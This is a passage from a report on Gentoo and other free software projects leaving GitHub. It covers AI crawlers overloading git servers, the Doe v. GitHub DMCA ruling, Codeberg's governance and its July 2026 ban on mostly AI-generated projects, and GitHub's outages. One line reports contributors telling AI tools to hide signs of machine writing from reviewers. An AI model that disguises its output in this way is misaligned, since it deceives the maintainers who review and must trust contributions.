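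The mirror also makes the code easy for other companies to collect. GitHub's terms don't restrict lawful use of public repositories by third parties. Under one clause, a firm that collects public content from GitHub to train commercial AI must let GitHub collect the public content of its own services in return, if it has at least 700 million monthly users. Smaller firms and academic researchers are exempt. GitHub evidently expects other companies to train on what it hosts.

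Deleting everything, as Helmert suggested, would achieve less under the current terms than he might have hoped. The licence to GitHub ends when the uploader removes the content, "unless other Users have forked it", and many users have forked Gentoo's main mirror. Deleting the mirror also wouldn't remove anything from models that GitHub or anyone else has already trained.

If Gentoo did leave GitHub completely, it would stop giving GitHub a new licence with every commit. Microsoft would then have to rely on the GPL or on copyright law to use Gentoo's new work, as any other company does, but it could still download the code.

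### How crawlers reach code elsewhere

A single git command can copy a whole repository with its history, and this puts fairly little strain on the server. Many AI crawlers instead follow links from page to page, as search engines do. A git website has an enormous number of pages because it can display every commit, and every file as it stood after each commit. A site that displays the history of Gentoo's main repository gained more than 100,000 pages in 2025. The server usually has to generate each page when it is requested, and a crawler may request thousands.

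OpenWrt, a free operating system for routers, has its own server. According to messages quoted in *Future of git.openwrt.org* (Spooren, 2025), "another wave" of AI scrapers overloaded it in July 2025. An administrator brought the load back to normal by adding stopgap defences and turning off the pages that display history. By then the machines that build OpenWrt were having trouble fetching updates, so Petr Štetiar temporarily pointed them at GitHub. The scrapers had made the project more dependent on GitHub, at least for a while, although Paul Spooren proposed using Codeberg instead.

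Two other defences came up in the thread. OpenWrt had been discussing whether to put its server behind Fastly, a commercial content delivery network that can absorb much of the traffic. David Woodhouse, who had the same problem at git.infradead.org, had installed Anubis and found it worked fairly well. Anubis makes a visitor's browser solve a small computational puzzle before showing the page. One person hardly notices the delay, but a crawler fetching a million pages has to solve a million puzzles or find a way round them.

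These measures protect servers from overload, but they don't make the code secret. OpenWrt hid its history pages, yet people could still copy the repository with git, and a company that wants Gentoo's ebuilds can do the same from any server that offers them. A host could require a login for downloads, but Gentoo's users need to fetch ebuilds without one. Maier's point from 2022 therefore applies to Codeberg and Gentoo's own servers as much as to GitHub.

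### Doe v. GitHub

A court might keep public code out of training even if changing hosts can't. In 2022 a group of anonymous programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI in California, on behalf of a proposed class of people with code on GitHub. They said Copilot sometimes reproduced their code without the attribution their licences require. The complaint included examples they called "essentially verbatim".

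Judge Jon Tigar dismissed many of the claims in May 2023, according to Knowing Machines' *Doe 1 v. GitHub*. After further amendments, three claims were left, two for breach of contract and one under section 1202(b) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which prohibits removing "copyright management information", such as an author's name or licence terms, from a work. Tigar also dismissed the DMCA claim. In December 2024, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed to review that decision before the rest of the case continued, as reported in Mealey's *9th Circuit Accepts Appeal In GitHub DMCA AI Case* (2025).

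The appeals court ruled for GitHub on 16 September 2026. Miller (2026) wrote for the three judges in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* that the programmers had shown enough risk of harm to bring the claim. The programmers lost because, by their own account, Copilot writes new code that never carried their names or licences, and section 1202(b) covers only the removal or alteration of such information from an existing copy.

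Each Gentoo ebuild begins with a copyright line and a line naming the GPL. If Copilot produced a close match for the nano ebuild without those lines, their absence would not be enough for a DMCA claim. Gentoo would need facts showing that somebody had removed them from a copy. Similarity can be circumstantial evidence of that, as CCIA's *Doe v. Github* (2026) acknowledges.

The court left open whether AI training itself can violate the DMCA. The programmers argued on appeal that the companies had violated it at the training stage, but the judges refused to consider this because the programmers had raised it too late. Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit* also reports that the programmers failed to give notice of a theory about AI inputs. CCIA, an industry association that filed a brief on GitHub's side, went further than the ruling when it announced that the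 court had saved AI training.

Companies welcomed the decision, and so did the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that had filed a brief against the programmers' reading of the law. *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim* (Mullin, 2026) called the ruling a big win for internet users and programmers, because the claim would have stretched a narrow provision into a new source of liability.

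The appeal concerned only the DMCA claim, so the ruling leaves the two contract claims for the lower court. None of the three claims is for ordinary copyright infringement, and the case may therefore end without settling whether a company may train on GPL code. The contract claims still come closest to what Hubbs asked in 2022, because open source licences attach conditions to the use of code. If the programmers won on those claims, the result could help Gentoo wherever it hosts its repositories.

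## Codeberg: who runs it, what it can carry and what it forbids

Gentoo now sends contributors to Codeberg, and so depends on a far smaller organisation than GitHub. In late 2025 Codeberg had three servers and two part-time employees. It also restricts what people may host. In July 2026, five months after Gentoo opened its mirror there, Codeberg's members voted to exclude projects that consist mostly of AI-generated code.

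### Members, staff and money

Codeberg e.V. is a registered association ("e.V.") under German law, founded in 2018. Anyone can use the site for free without joining the association. Individuals who join pay at least €24 a year, according to Codeberg, and choose between active membership, which includes a vote, and supporting membership, which doesn't. Companies pay at least €100 and get no vote.

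The members discuss proposals at an Annual Assembly and vote on them afterwards. Every two years they elect a Presidium of up to eight people to carry out the Assembly's decisions and oversee the association's direction. The Presidium appoints an Executive Board of up to three, which runs the site from day to day and is liable for it.

The figures below come from a letter Codeberg sent its members in late 2025 and from its later post on the 2026 budget.

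| | Latest published figure |
|---|---|
| Paying members | 1,691 (budget post) |
| Members with a vote | 786 of 1,208 (late 2025) |
| Registered accounts | just over 200,000 (late 2025) |
| Repositories | more than 300,000 (late 2025) |
| Paid staff | two, both part-time (late 2025) |

One of the employees, Andreas Shimokawa, is a system administrator and developer. The other, Anja Hänel, joined in September 2025 to take over office work that had been taking up some of his time. Volunteers do most of the remaining work.

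Codeberg spent about €300 in 2019. Its budget has since grown much larger, and it published its budget plan for the first time for 2026, but the announcement doesn't include the total. If every member paid the €24 minimum, fees would bring in about €40,600 a year. The real income is probably higher, because companies pay more and many people donate. Codeberg had 362 public patrons on Liberapay, a site for recurring donations.

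Codeberg is proud to have no large sponsor or investor who could put pressure on it. The association's members vote on the budget, auditors check the spending, and some money is set aside for emergencies. A buyer is therefore unlikely to change the site's direction, as many developers feel Microsoft did with GitHub. But the small budget limits how much Codeberg can host.

### Servers and storage

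Codeberg runs most of its services on its own machines in a rented facility in Berlin, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. Another volunteer association provides the network and rack space, and commercial hosts such as Hetzner help with backups and protection against attacks.

Many of Codeberg's machines are old. One server ran on a single processor because the slot for the second was damaged. In 2025 Codeberg replaced it with a donated Dell that had more than twice the memory. Codeberg was also looking into using broken Apple laptops to run automated code checks, which don't need a working screen or keyboard.

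A project must ask Codeberg before using more than 750 MiB for git data or 1.5 GiB for packages, large files and attachments. An account or organisation also needs permission for more than 100 repositories. Codeberg sets no fixed maximum for free software with a good reason to be large, but it may refuse a project whose demands it considers unreasonable. It doesn't sell extra space, partly because it wants every free software project to have the same chances.

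Gentoo's main repository was 2.11 GB in 2024, more than two and a half times the threshold for git data. In the worst case, full copies of all its GitHub forks would have filled about half of one of the 8 TB drives that Codeberg bought in 2025.

In July 2026 Codeberg wrote that a type of drive it had bought for €700 a few years earlier cost €3,700 and was often out of stock. At that price, a year of minimum fees from all 1,691 members would buy about eleven drives. Codeberg can still expand, but it has more reason to refuse projects that use space carelessly.

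Codeberg doesn't let users set up mirrors that fetch updates from another site. People trying out the service used to create such mirrors and leave them running after they lost interest, which wasted disk space and traffic. Gentoo therefore has to push each update to Codeberg. This is a small inconvenience for a project with its own git server, but a casual user who wants to back up a GitHub repository has to write a script or push by hand.

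### Attacks and outages

In February 2025 attackers used Codeberg's notifications to harass its users. They created repositories, opened issues and tagged other people, who then got abusive emails. GamingOnLinux's *Open source non profit platform Codeberg suffering from hate campaigns* (2025) reports that Codeberg blocked the function and deleted the accounts, but only after the system had sent many emails. The attackers targeted projects that advocate tolerance and equal rights.

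Spam is a more routine nuisance. In *Codeberg new LLM policy*, a thread on a Zig programming language forum, one developer recalled two waves of automatically generated issues within a year. Codeberg quickly deleted the ones in his repository, but new issues there still get oddly high numbers.

Codeberg has also faced denial-of-service attacks, which flood a server with junk traffic. During one, Codeberg reported data arriving at the full speed of its connection. It first restored the website and git access over HTTPS, then access over SSH, which many developers use to push code. Automated checks and hosted web pages were still down at that point.

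Some of Codeberg's slowdowns start in its own systems. In late 2025 the database suddenly slowed down every few days, and Codeberg usually had to restart Forgejo to clear the backlog. AI crawlers make such problems worse because many of the pages they request, such as issue lists for every combination of filters, put a heavy load on the database.

Codeberg's letter to members describes these problems but gives no availability percentage. The incidents alone can't show whether Codeberg is down more often than GitHub, which has had serious outages too. The software developer Maganti (2026) notes in *GitHub has alternatives, but no replacement* that GitHub called two of its recent outages "not acceptable". For Gentoo, an outage at Codeberg only delays outside contributions.

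### What changes for a project coming from GitHub

Forgejo has issues, pull requests, reviews and forks, arranged much as on GitHub, so people usually find their way around quickly. Projects have more trouble with workflows, the files that define their automated checks. Forgejo's workflow format is nearly the same as GitHub's, but its developers aim to make the system familiar and don't promise that every GitHub workflow will run.

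A workflow that specifies GitHub's `ubuntu-latest` machine can wait forever on a forge that has no machine with that label. Workflows also reuse steps from other repositories by short names such as `actions/checkout`. Forgejo fetches these from a different server, which may lack the less common ones. Steps that call GitHub's programming interface, for example to label a pull request, can fail because Forgejo's interface is similar but not identical.

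Codeberg also has limited capacity for automated testing. GitHub lends public projects machines with several operating systems and processor types. Codeberg asks projects with heavy testing needs to request resources first, and projects must apply to use Woodpecker, the older of its two systems for automated checks. In late 2025, Codeberg was still investigating how to offer machines with ARM processors. Gentoo largely avoids these problems because it checks pull requests with its own script, which it had to adapt to Codeberg.

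A project that leaves GitHub may miss its users more than any feature. Maganti argues that many sites can host a repository but very few can host a community, because most people already have a GitHub account and know its conventions. People also find projects there by chance. Forgejo's developers are working on federation, which would let people on separate Forgejo sites work together without registering on each one, but Maganti still considered it experimental in August 2026.

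### The vote of July 2026

The 2026 Assembly considered two proposals about AI. The first commits Codeberg never to train generative AI on its users' code or data. *Codeberg Bans Cryptocurrency And LLM-Generated Code Projects* (Posch, 2026) describes it as a ban on scraping code for language models, but the text binds only Codeberg.

The second proposal was more controversial because it changed what people may host. Members approved it by 358 votes to 144, with 14 abstentions, in a ballot that closed on 22 July. Codeberg said about half of its active members voted, which implies that a little over 1,000 were eligible. About 71% of those who voted yes or no were in favour, but they made up only about a third of eligible members and fewer than one in 500 account holders.

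The new clause forbids users from sharing projects that "mostly consist of code written by 'generative AI'-tools", and names Claude and OpenAI Codex as examples of such tools. The stated reasons are that these projects have an "unclear copyright status" and few safeguards against harmful code. Borisov points out in *Codeberg Git Hosting Platform Bans Projects Mostly Written by Generative AI* that the clause has no exception for code that a person has since reviewed.

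The copyright reason doesn't fit the rule well. If the ownership of AI-generated code is unclear, it is as unclear for one file as for a whole project, yet Codeberg allows the file. Gentoo, which bans AI-assisted contributions partly over copyright, is more consistent on this point because it makes no exception for small amounts.

### Why Codeberg wanted the rule

Greshake Tzovaras, Otto Richter and William Zijl explained the decision in Codeberg's *Protecting our FLOSS commons from LLMs* (FLOSS is free/libre and open source software, and LLMs are large language models). Richter and Zijl had been appointed to the Executive Board for 2025–26. The post is mostly about costs and trust, and barely repeats the two reasons in the clause.

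Their most practical argument concerns "vibe-coded" projects, which people make by telling an AI model what they want and paying little attention to the code. According to Codeberg, some projects with a single developer and almost no users consume as many resources as its largest community projects, or more. They run heavy automated tests and publish large files for many kinds of computer, sometimes more kinds than they seem to have users. Codeberg doesn't want to spend donations on these "ghost projects".

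This is a good reason for a rule about resources, but the post doesn't include figures for how much of Codeberg's storage or testing capacity such projects use. Theo, a programmer and YouTuber who had given Codeberg thousands of dollars weeks earlier, accepted the argument about resources but little else in Codeberg's case. According to *Codeberg bans vibe-coded projects and Theo regrets donating*, a summary of his video, he would have supported restrictions and donated more if Codeberg had first explained how much of its capacity these projects use.

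The other problems described in the post are real but have less to do with the rule. Crawlers collecting training data overload Codeberg, and will presumably keep doing so whether or not it hosts AI-written projects. Excluding those projects won't make drives cheaper either, though Codeberg may need fewer of them. Another objection in the post is to the electricity and water that data centres use, which a small forge can do almost nothing about.

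Codeberg's argument about trust is harder to measure but closer to what Gentoo's developers worry about. Codeberg says AI use adds reviewing work and also makes contributors suspicious of each other. Some tell their AI tools to hide the signs of machine writing, so reviewers become warier, and people who did the work themselves get accused of using AI. Codeberg expects this to make collaboration less rewarding, and fears that more people will then generate a program for their own use instead of improving an existing one.

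OMG! Ubuntu's *Codeberg bans AI generated code* (2026) compares the decision with a recent one at Flathub, a site that distributes Linux applications. Flathub was mainly protecting its volunteer reviewers, while Codeberg also wanted to avoid paying to store the code. Gentoo's burden resembles Flathub's because its developers have to read what people send them, whereas Codeberg can host a project for years without its staff reading the code.

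### How Codeberg enforces it

Codeberg told users not to expect mass deletions. Its moderators won't draw up a list of offending repositories, and the association doesn't plan to spend much time or money scanning for AI-written code. It published informal guidelines and said it would work out the details from actual cases.

Under the guidelines, the rule is unlikely to affect projects with an active community or a substantial history that predates language models. Maintainers who accept some AI-generated contributions, even knowingly, should also be safe as long as their project doesn't otherwise use AI heavily. Codeberg discourages small AI-written experiments and personal scripts but will probably tolerate them.

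Codeberg may no longer welcome projects that AI agents create on their own, projects that people write and maintain with heavy use of AI, or projects that consume far more resources than the people involved could have used by working by hand. Their owners don't have to leave immediately, but Codeberg suggests that another host might suit them better.

The guidelines are more lenient than the clause in some places and stricter in others. A small script written entirely by Claude breaks the clause, but Codeberg would probably allow it. The guidelines also discourage projects "heavily tied" to AI tools, while the clause covers only who or what wrote the code. Jarkko Sakkinen, a developer, asked Codeberg about a case like this. He had spent at least five months assembling a desktop system for running language models, by his account almost entirely by hand. The clause would allow it, but he could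 reasonably worry about the guidelines. He already kept his plugins for an AI tool on GitHub and his hand-written projects on Codeberg.

By 24 October, Codeberg's blog had no further posts, and so no announcement of removals or changes to the rule. Moderators may have acted on individual reports without announcing it.

SourceHut, a forge where people contribute mainly by email, had been considering a similar step. SourceHut's *ToS changes and LLMs* (2026) explains that it invited all its users in August to discuss a restriction or ban, and that its staff then decided to change the terms. The users did not get a vote, as Codeberg's members had.

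### The dispute over "mostly" and neutrality

Armin Ronacher, who created the Python web framework Flask, wants GitHub to have serious competition, preferably some of it from associations like Codeberg. In *Codeberg Divides*, Ronacher (2026) argues that the rule makes this less likely. He says he couldn't assign percentages of authorship to his own recent projects. A programmer may ask an AI model for a function, rewrite half of it and then have the model fix a bug in the rewritten half. Git records who committed the result, but not how much of each line came from the model.

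Ronacher expects the vague wording to drive away people who use AI but don't let it do everything. He would have preferred a complete ban, because developers would at least know what was allowed. If Codeberg's real concern is spam or wasted resources, he thinks it should write rules about those.

Codeberg admitted in its post that it could not give "an easy answer" about which projects the change affects. On the Zig forum, a self-described member of the association agreed that nobody could enforce the rule completely, but valued it as a signal that Codeberg doesn't want mostly vibe-coded projects. Another participant thought the rule was mainly useful for giving staff grounds to remove a project that causes trouble.

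Codeberg already relies on staff discretion in other areas. Free software contributors may keep up to 100 MB of private material there, and Codeberg concedes in its FAQ that this rule "is not the most precise" and that staff mostly decide case by case. Such discretion takes a small team little effort and probably works well for most users, but less well for someone deciding whether to move a ten-year-old project, who can't know how next year's moderators will interpret "mostly". Ronacher is right that this uncertainty is a drawback, and the informal guidelines reduce it only a little, because Codeberg hasn't made them part of its terms.

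More broadly, he writes that he needs the company or association that hosts his code to be "predictable and reasonably neutral" towards open source software, but doesn't need it to be democratic. He thinks a democratic host can be worse than a corporation if it has no clear constitution to stop a majority of members from voting out projects that depend on the site.

Maganti was not surprised by the vote. He wrote that Codeberg had always presented itself as a "mission-driven alternative to GitHub, not neutral infrastructure", and he did not mean this as a criticism. He was interested in how disappointed people were, since many had wanted Codeberg to be a better GitHub that would take everyone.

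Codeberg's documents support Maganti. Codeberg has long required free licences for public work, discouraged private repositories and turned away commercial projects. In its FAQ, it rules out becoming a "general-purpose code forge". Nobody who read those pages could have expected a neutral host. But Ronacher's complaint about predictability doesn't depend on Codeberg having promised neutrality, because a developer could have accepted every existing restriction, moved a project there in the spring and found in July that the members had added another.

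The blogger マリウス writes all his code by hand, so the ban didn't affect his projects, but he decided to leave Codeberg a few months after arriving, as he explains in *I Regret Migrating to Codeberg*. The proposal dated from 29 June, and he first heard of it from a banner on the site after the vote was over. He also disliked being told that real projects have communities, since in his experience most free software comes from people working alone.

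According to the summary of Theo's video, Codeberg responded to complaints about secrecy by saying that it relies on volunteers who don't have time to publish every discussion, and that anyone who wants a say can join. The membership fee is low enough that this is a fair answer for people who want to vote. It is less helpful to people who only want to know about a rule before it takes effect, and Codeberg could have posted a banner for them in June with very little effort.

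マリウス proposed that authors declare AI-generated code when they create a repository. Codeberg could then put those projects on separate machines with strict quotas and perhaps charge for them. This would deal with the ghost projects more directly than a ban. But Codeberg doesn't accept payment for exceptions to its rules, because that could endanger its non-profit status and would take time away from free software projects. It could still set quotas without charging, though moderators would have to check whether the declarations were true.

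The same Assembly also banned cryptocurrency projects, as an example of content that "harms the reputation of Codeberg". In the public thread, reproduced in traeai's *Codeberg Bans Cryptocurrency Projects*, users asked how closely related to cryptocurrency a project had to be to fall under the ban, and one listed common encryption libraries that might. Codeberg answered that it could not rewrite the text once voting had begun, but the Presidium or Board could make small clarifications afterwards. This ban supports Ronacher's point about predictability more than the AI rule does, because harm to a reputation depends on who is judging, while wasted disk space can be measured.

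### One repository under both rules

Suppose a Gentoo user keeps a personal collection of 40 ebuilds on Codeberg, each 50 lines long. She wrote 30 of them, and Claude wrote the other 10. Claude also wrote a 3,000-line program that checks for new releases of the software she uses.

To apply Codeberg's rule, a moderator has to consider the repository as a whole. Claude wrote most of its lines (3,500 of 5,000, or 70%) but only 11 of its 41 files (about 27%). Whether the repository passes therefore depends on whether the moderator counts files, lines or something else, which the clause doesn't specify. Codeberg would probably tolerate the collection anyway, since it is small and uses few resources.

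Gentoo's rule applies to each contribution she makes to the project, without any counting, and doesn't cover what she keeps in her own repository.

| Question | Codeberg | Gentoo |
|---|---|---|
| May she publish the whole collection? | Unclear under the terms, but probably tolerated | Gentoo's ban doesn't apply to her own repository |
| May she send Gentoo an ebuild she wrote herself? | Yes | Yes |
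| May she send Gentoo an ebuild Claude wrote? | Discouraged, because it breaks Gentoo's policy | No |
| Does it help if she checks Claude's work carefully? | The terms make no exception for this | No |

The third row shows how the two rules can work together. Codeberg's guidelines discourage users from sending AI-generated contributions to projects that don't accept them, so if somebody kept sending AI-generated ebuilds to Gentoo, its developers could reject them and also report the person to Codeberg.

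The rules differ more over third-party software. Gentoo may package a program written entirely by an AI agent, as long as a person writes the ebuild. Codeberg may refuse to host the same program, but the ebuild could still appear in Gentoo's mirror there, because the ebuild doesn't contain the program's code.

### Whether the rule affects Gentoo's mirror

The July rule gives Gentoo no reason to worry about its mirror. People wrote the vast majority of the repository, much of it before AI coding tools existed, and hundreds of them still work on it. Any AI-assisted ebuilds that slipped past reviewers would not change this, since Codeberg's guidelines expressly protect maintainers who unknowingly accept such work. Ebuilds for cryptocurrency programs also don't make a general Linux distribution a cryptocurrency project on any sensible reading.

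The rule may create a little extra work for Gentoo's maintainers, who would have to update the download address in a program's ebuild if its developers had to leave Codeberg. They already do this whenever a project moves. Codeberg's request about forks suggests that storage is more likely to cause friction with Gentoo, which still has other repositories to bring over.

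## Projects that left GitHub, projects that stayed, and what it cost them

Zig, a programming language project that, like Gentoo, bans AI-written contributions, moved from GitHub to Codeberg on 26 November 2025, about six weeks before Gentoo published its plan. Guix had moved to Codeberg in May 2025 from an email-based system. Nixpkgs, a package collection whose repository is not much larger than Gentoo's, had serious trouble with GitHub in November 2025 but stayed.

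### Zig left because its checks stopped working

Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, explained the move in the Zig Software Foundation's *Migrating from GitHub to Codeberg* (2025). His main complaint was about GitHub Actions, which runs a project's automated checks. He wrote that it chose jobs "seemingly at random" and that Zig's developers could not intervene by hand, so the queue grew until even commits to the main branch went unchecked. Zig could have bought more machines to get around this, but Kelley did not want to spend donations on them.

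According to *Zig quits GitHub, gripes about Microsoft's AI obsession*, daily.dev's summary of a press report, a bug in GitHub Actions could make the machines that run the checks hang indefinitely. GitHub did not address the bug for years, although people had reported it several times.

Kelley blamed the neglect on Microsoft's enthusiasm for AI and called the erratic queue "vibe-scheduling". He was guessing about GitHub's priorities, and the bugs would have been just as bad without Copilot. He predicted fewer violations of Zig's AI ban on Codeberg, because GitHub had been pushing its "file an issue with Copilot" feature at everyone. That was closer to Gentoo's complaint, but he called it a bonus, while Copilot was Gentoo's main reason for moving. Kelley also resented Microsoft's ownership of GitHub and mentioned GitHub's relationship with ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency.

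Zig's official repository was on GitHub, so Zig had more to move than Gentoo. Kelley made the GitHub copy read-only and declared the Codeberg one official the same day. He left existing issues and pull requests on GitHub and started numbering new ones at 30000 so they wouldn't share numbers with the old ones. People had to recreate an old issue on Codeberg only if they wanted to edit it or comment on it. This took very little work, but it left ten years of discussion on a site the project no longer uses.

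Kelley worried more about money, because Zig gets a large part of its income through GitHub Sponsors, a service for recurring donations. He now considered that a liability and asked donors to switch to Every.org, a non-profit. Zig also stopped rewarding GitHub sponsors with a mention on its home page or in its release notes. There are no good figures for how many donors switched, or how many people contributed to the project before and after the move.

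### Guix came from email

Guix had accepted patches and bug reports by email for more than a decade. Contributors didn't need an account, and many experienced ones worked quickly by email. But in a survey of about 900 people, published in January 2025, contributors often described email as an obstacle. The project had also written a good deal of software to make the system bearable, including a web interface called mumi.

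Ludovic Courtès proposed moving Guix to Codeberg. Of the 49 team members who could respond to the final version of the proposal, 33 did. Twenty-four supported it, nine accepted it and nobody disapproved. The repository moved on 25 May 2025, and contributors could keep using email until the end of the year.

Guix therefore had no dispute with GitHub. Its developers wanted GitHub-style pull requests, because newcomers already know them, on a site that runs free software and is operated by a non-profit. Gentoo's Council found the same combination attractive two months later.

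In *One year with Codeberg*, Courtès (2026) called the service very good, with downtime that was usually short and clearly announced. The project had planned less well for automated builds. Its old service built packages from emailed patches, but nobody adapted that part to Codeberg. For several months, reviewers had to check for themselves that pull requests would not break anything, which Courtès considered unsustainable. Courtès then spent most of a week setting up a replacement, which started in September 2025. It built packages for only one type of processor, while the old service had covered several.

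The only before-and-after figures come from Guix, and they are weak. In its first months on Codeberg, the number of author names in its git log rose from 104 one month to 142 the next. But the count included people who still sent patches by email, and it listed some of them twice because their names appear differently on patches sent through the mailing list. One Guix contributor concluded that the move had not hurt contributions and that nobody could yet say it had helped, and two months of data can't support a stronger conclusion. Courtès writes that more than 400 people contribute code each year, but he doesn't compare contributions before and after the move.

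Guix also gave up mumi, software that still worked. Arun Isaac, who wrote most of it with a colleague, said in Guix's *Migrating repositories, issues, and patches to Codeberg* that he was "simultaneously saddened and relieved" to see it go. He preferred email but conceded that pull requests would make it easier for people to start contributing.

Guix users depend on Codeberg too. According to Guix's *IRC channel logs* (2026), one user could not update a system in March 2026 because codeberg.org refused the connection, and another participant thought an attack on the site was probably the cause. Guix still keeps a mirror at its old address.

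### The departures of 2026

Reliability was the main complaint in 2026. Mitchell Hashimoto announced in late April that Ghostty, a terminal program, would leave GitHub. In a passage Maganti quotes, he wrote that an Actions outage had kept him from reviewing pull requests for about two hours that day. He had not chosen a new host and was talking to several.

GHCup, which installs the tools for programming in Haskell, moved to Codeberg. In the forum thread *Haskell on Codeberg*, the person who set up a Haskell organisation there offered it to anyone who wanted to leave "that increasingly unstable platform". GHCup's own announcement in the thread gives only the new address, so its maintainers may have had other reasons for moving. The thread mentions Codeberg's policy against AI-written projects, which suggests it was written after the July vote.

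Anita Graser, who develops MovingPandas, a Python library for analysing movement data, and a related tool called Trajectools, moved her projects in stages. In *Trajectools is moving to Codeberg*, Graser (2025) explained that she wanted her projects on European infrastructure that fitted her values. She kept a copy on GitHub but took bug reports only on Codeberg. In September 2026, after more than a year of testing, she announced in *MovingPandas is moving to Codeberg* (Graser, 2026) that her remaining projects would follow. She was happy with Codeberg and had noticed GitHub's performance decline further.

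| Project | AI | Reliability and ease of use | Ownership, values or jurisdiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gentoo | Main reason in January 2026 | Heavy interface, awkward reviews | Codeberg closer to free software principles |
| Zig | A "bonus", and blamed for neglect | Main reason | Microsoft's ownership |
| Guix | None given | Email hard for newcomers | Free software, non-profit host |
| Ghostty | Not the main reason | Main reason | Not the main reason |
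| GHCup | None given | Only in the organiser's invitation | None given |
| MovingPandas and Trajectools | Not the main reason | Added in 2026 | Main reason in 2025 |

Gentoo is the only project in the table that put Copilot first.

### GitHub's growth and outages

GitHub agrees that it has had a reliability problem. In April, GitHub (2026) wrote that it had begun expanding its capacity tenfold in October 2025, but by February 2026 needed to design for 30 times its current scale. It said the main cause was the rapid growth of work by AI agents since late December. A single pull request can involve file storage, search, notifications, permissions and several databases, so extra activity puts pressure on many systems at once.

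On 23 April a fault in GitHub's merge queue, which combines approved pull requests in order, made some merges undo earlier ones. It affected 2,092 pull requests in 658 repositories. The undone changes were still in the git history, but GitHub could not safely repair every repository automatically.

The monthly figures kept rising:

| Per month | April 2026 post | August 2026 post |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | 1.4 billion | 2.9 billion |
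| Merged pull requests | 90 million | about 130 million |
| New repositories | 20 million | about 24 million |

On 17 August GitHub was down or impaired for 7 hours and 47 minutes. GitHub's *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead* (2026) traces the outage to a new peak in traffic, which overloaded a component in a data centre in the central United States. Users could not log in, and the failure spread to pull requests, issues, Actions and Copilot. Some Copilot programs kept retrying failed requests, which added traffic while engineers tried to restore service. GitHub attributed this outage and an Actions failure on 6 August to insufficient capacity, and wrote that growth explained the pressure but did not excuse the outages.

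Incident counts give a poor picture of the year. GitHub reported eight incidents in July (GitHub, 2026) and five in August (GitHub, 2026), although August was clearly worse. There were eight in October, according to a notice on GitHub's *clone stats* page.

GitHub's explanation makes it harder to separate reliability from AI as reasons for leaving. A maintainer who left over slow pages in September 2026 may have left because of other people's AI agents, even if she had no objection to AI. This doesn't apply to Zig, which left a few weeks before the surge GitHub describes.

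GitHub's remedy, moving its load to Microsoft's Azure cloud service, won't please people who object to Microsoft. Azure carried about 58% of that load by August, up from 12% in May.

### Nixpkgs stayed

Nixpkgs holds the build instructions for the Nix package manager and the NixOS distribution, much as Gentoo's repository holds ebuilds. In November 2025 GitHub told the Nixpkgs maintainers that routine maintenance on the repository kept failing and that it was having trouble keeping its copies of the repository consistent. If the problem had grown worse, Nixpkgs could have become read-only, which would have blocked all merges.

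The Nixpkgs core team (2025) reported that Nixpkgs and its forks took up about 83 GiB on GitHub, which stores a repository and all its forks together. That total covered some 20,000 forks, every pull request and the temporary merges that automated checks create. A bare copy of Nixpkgs itself, with its full history, took up 2.5 GiB, about 3% of the total. The team found no sign that users' downloads had contributed to the failures.

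Gentoo's repository is not much smaller than Nixpkgs', but it has only about a ninth as many forks. On a forge that stored each fork as a full copy, Nixpkgs' 20,000 forks would need about 49 TiB, roughly four times all the data Codeberg stored when Guix was considering moving there. AGit would avoid most of that storage, but Nixpkgs would still need a host for its bots and automated checks.

GitHub's engineers met the team and eventually found the cause. A bot that proposes package updates was opening pull requests through an interface that failed to copy the bot's changes into the shared storage. The fault affected repositories all over GitHub. The Nixpkgs core team (2026) announced that by January 2026 GitHub had fixed it and given NixOS its Enterprise Cloud plan for free, with higher limits for Actions and finer control over permissions. Zig had waited years for a fix to a bug in Actions,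 so projects seem to benefit a lot when they can get GitHub's attention.

The plan came with marketing emails to the organisation's members. For some, the unsubscribe links led to error pages, and one member kept getting emails after leaving the enterprise account. GitHub agreed that it should not send such emails to open source projects but had no immediate fix. One member disliked relying even more on GitHub but admitted that the new plan was progress. Another replied that without GitHub, Nixpkgs would have to depend on somebody else.

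### What leaving costs

Contributors have to register on another site, and some won't. Maganti has run his own forge for years but says he probably wouldn't create an account on a stranger's forge to report a small bug. One person who tried to search GHCup's issues on Codeberg got an error message until they registered. Another participant pointed out that GitHub also restricts visitors who aren't logged in. Guix contributors used to need only an email address, so registration was a new obstacle, even though the pull requests were easier.

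A project that leaves GitHub also becomes harder to find. Zig's read-only copy on GitHub still had 42,945 stars in May 2026, according to Gitpedia's *Zig* (2026), but these stars, which work as bookmarks, don't move with the project. This may matter less than it used to. Maganti once found many projects through a feed of what people he followed had starred, but he has almost stopped looking at it since GitHub redesigned it.

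Automated checks caused the most trouble in practice. Iain (2026), in *Which of your GitHub Actions survive a move to Codeberg*, warns that many workflows fail when copied across, and that one reports success while doing nothing. The false success is more dangerous than the failures, because maintainers may merge broken code without realising that nothing tested it. GHCup had earlier moved in the other direction. In its resolutions for 2023, it described returning to GitHub after struggling to support the FreeBSD operating system through GitLab's automated checks.

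Old issues are easier to deal with. Zig left them on GitHub, and Guix kept its email archive online. CodeMirror, a code editor for web pages, planned to copy its issues to its developer's own Forgejo server under the same numbers, and to archive the originals on GitHub so old links would still work.

In *Git with the times*, Dolezal (2026) advises teams to find out which step is slowing them down before they change hosts, since many delays aren't caused by the host.

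### Whether the departures amount to a trend

GitHub had more than 180 million users in October 2025 and had added 36 million in a year, according to heise online's *GitHub* (2025). At nearly 100,000 new accounts a day, it gained as many every two or three days as Codeberg had in total. Gentoo made about 9,400 commits a month in 2025, roughly one for every 300,000 commits on GitHub in August 2026.

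Activity in public projects also grew. GitHub's *Q1 2026 Innovation Graph update* (2026) reports that pushes and pull requests to public repositories in other economies rose by 16% in the quarter when Gentoo opened its Codeberg mirror. AI agents probably account for some of this increase, and the departure of a few thousand volunteers would not show up in such totals.

Codeberg is growing quickly from a small base. Its membership doubled between January and late 2025, according to daily.dev, and had risen another 40% by the time of Codeberg's budget post. Members are people who pay to support the association, so their number is a better measure of support for Codeberg than of how many projects have moved there.

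The departures look like a real trend among established volunteer projects whose developers care who runs their tools, but they are not a mass departure from GitHub. The well-known cases are also a biased sample, because projects tend to announce that they are leaving but rarely that they are staying. Codeberg's July rule may slow the trend, since Ronacher expects people who use AI to feel unwelcome there even when their projects comply.

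### Why Gentoo had less to move

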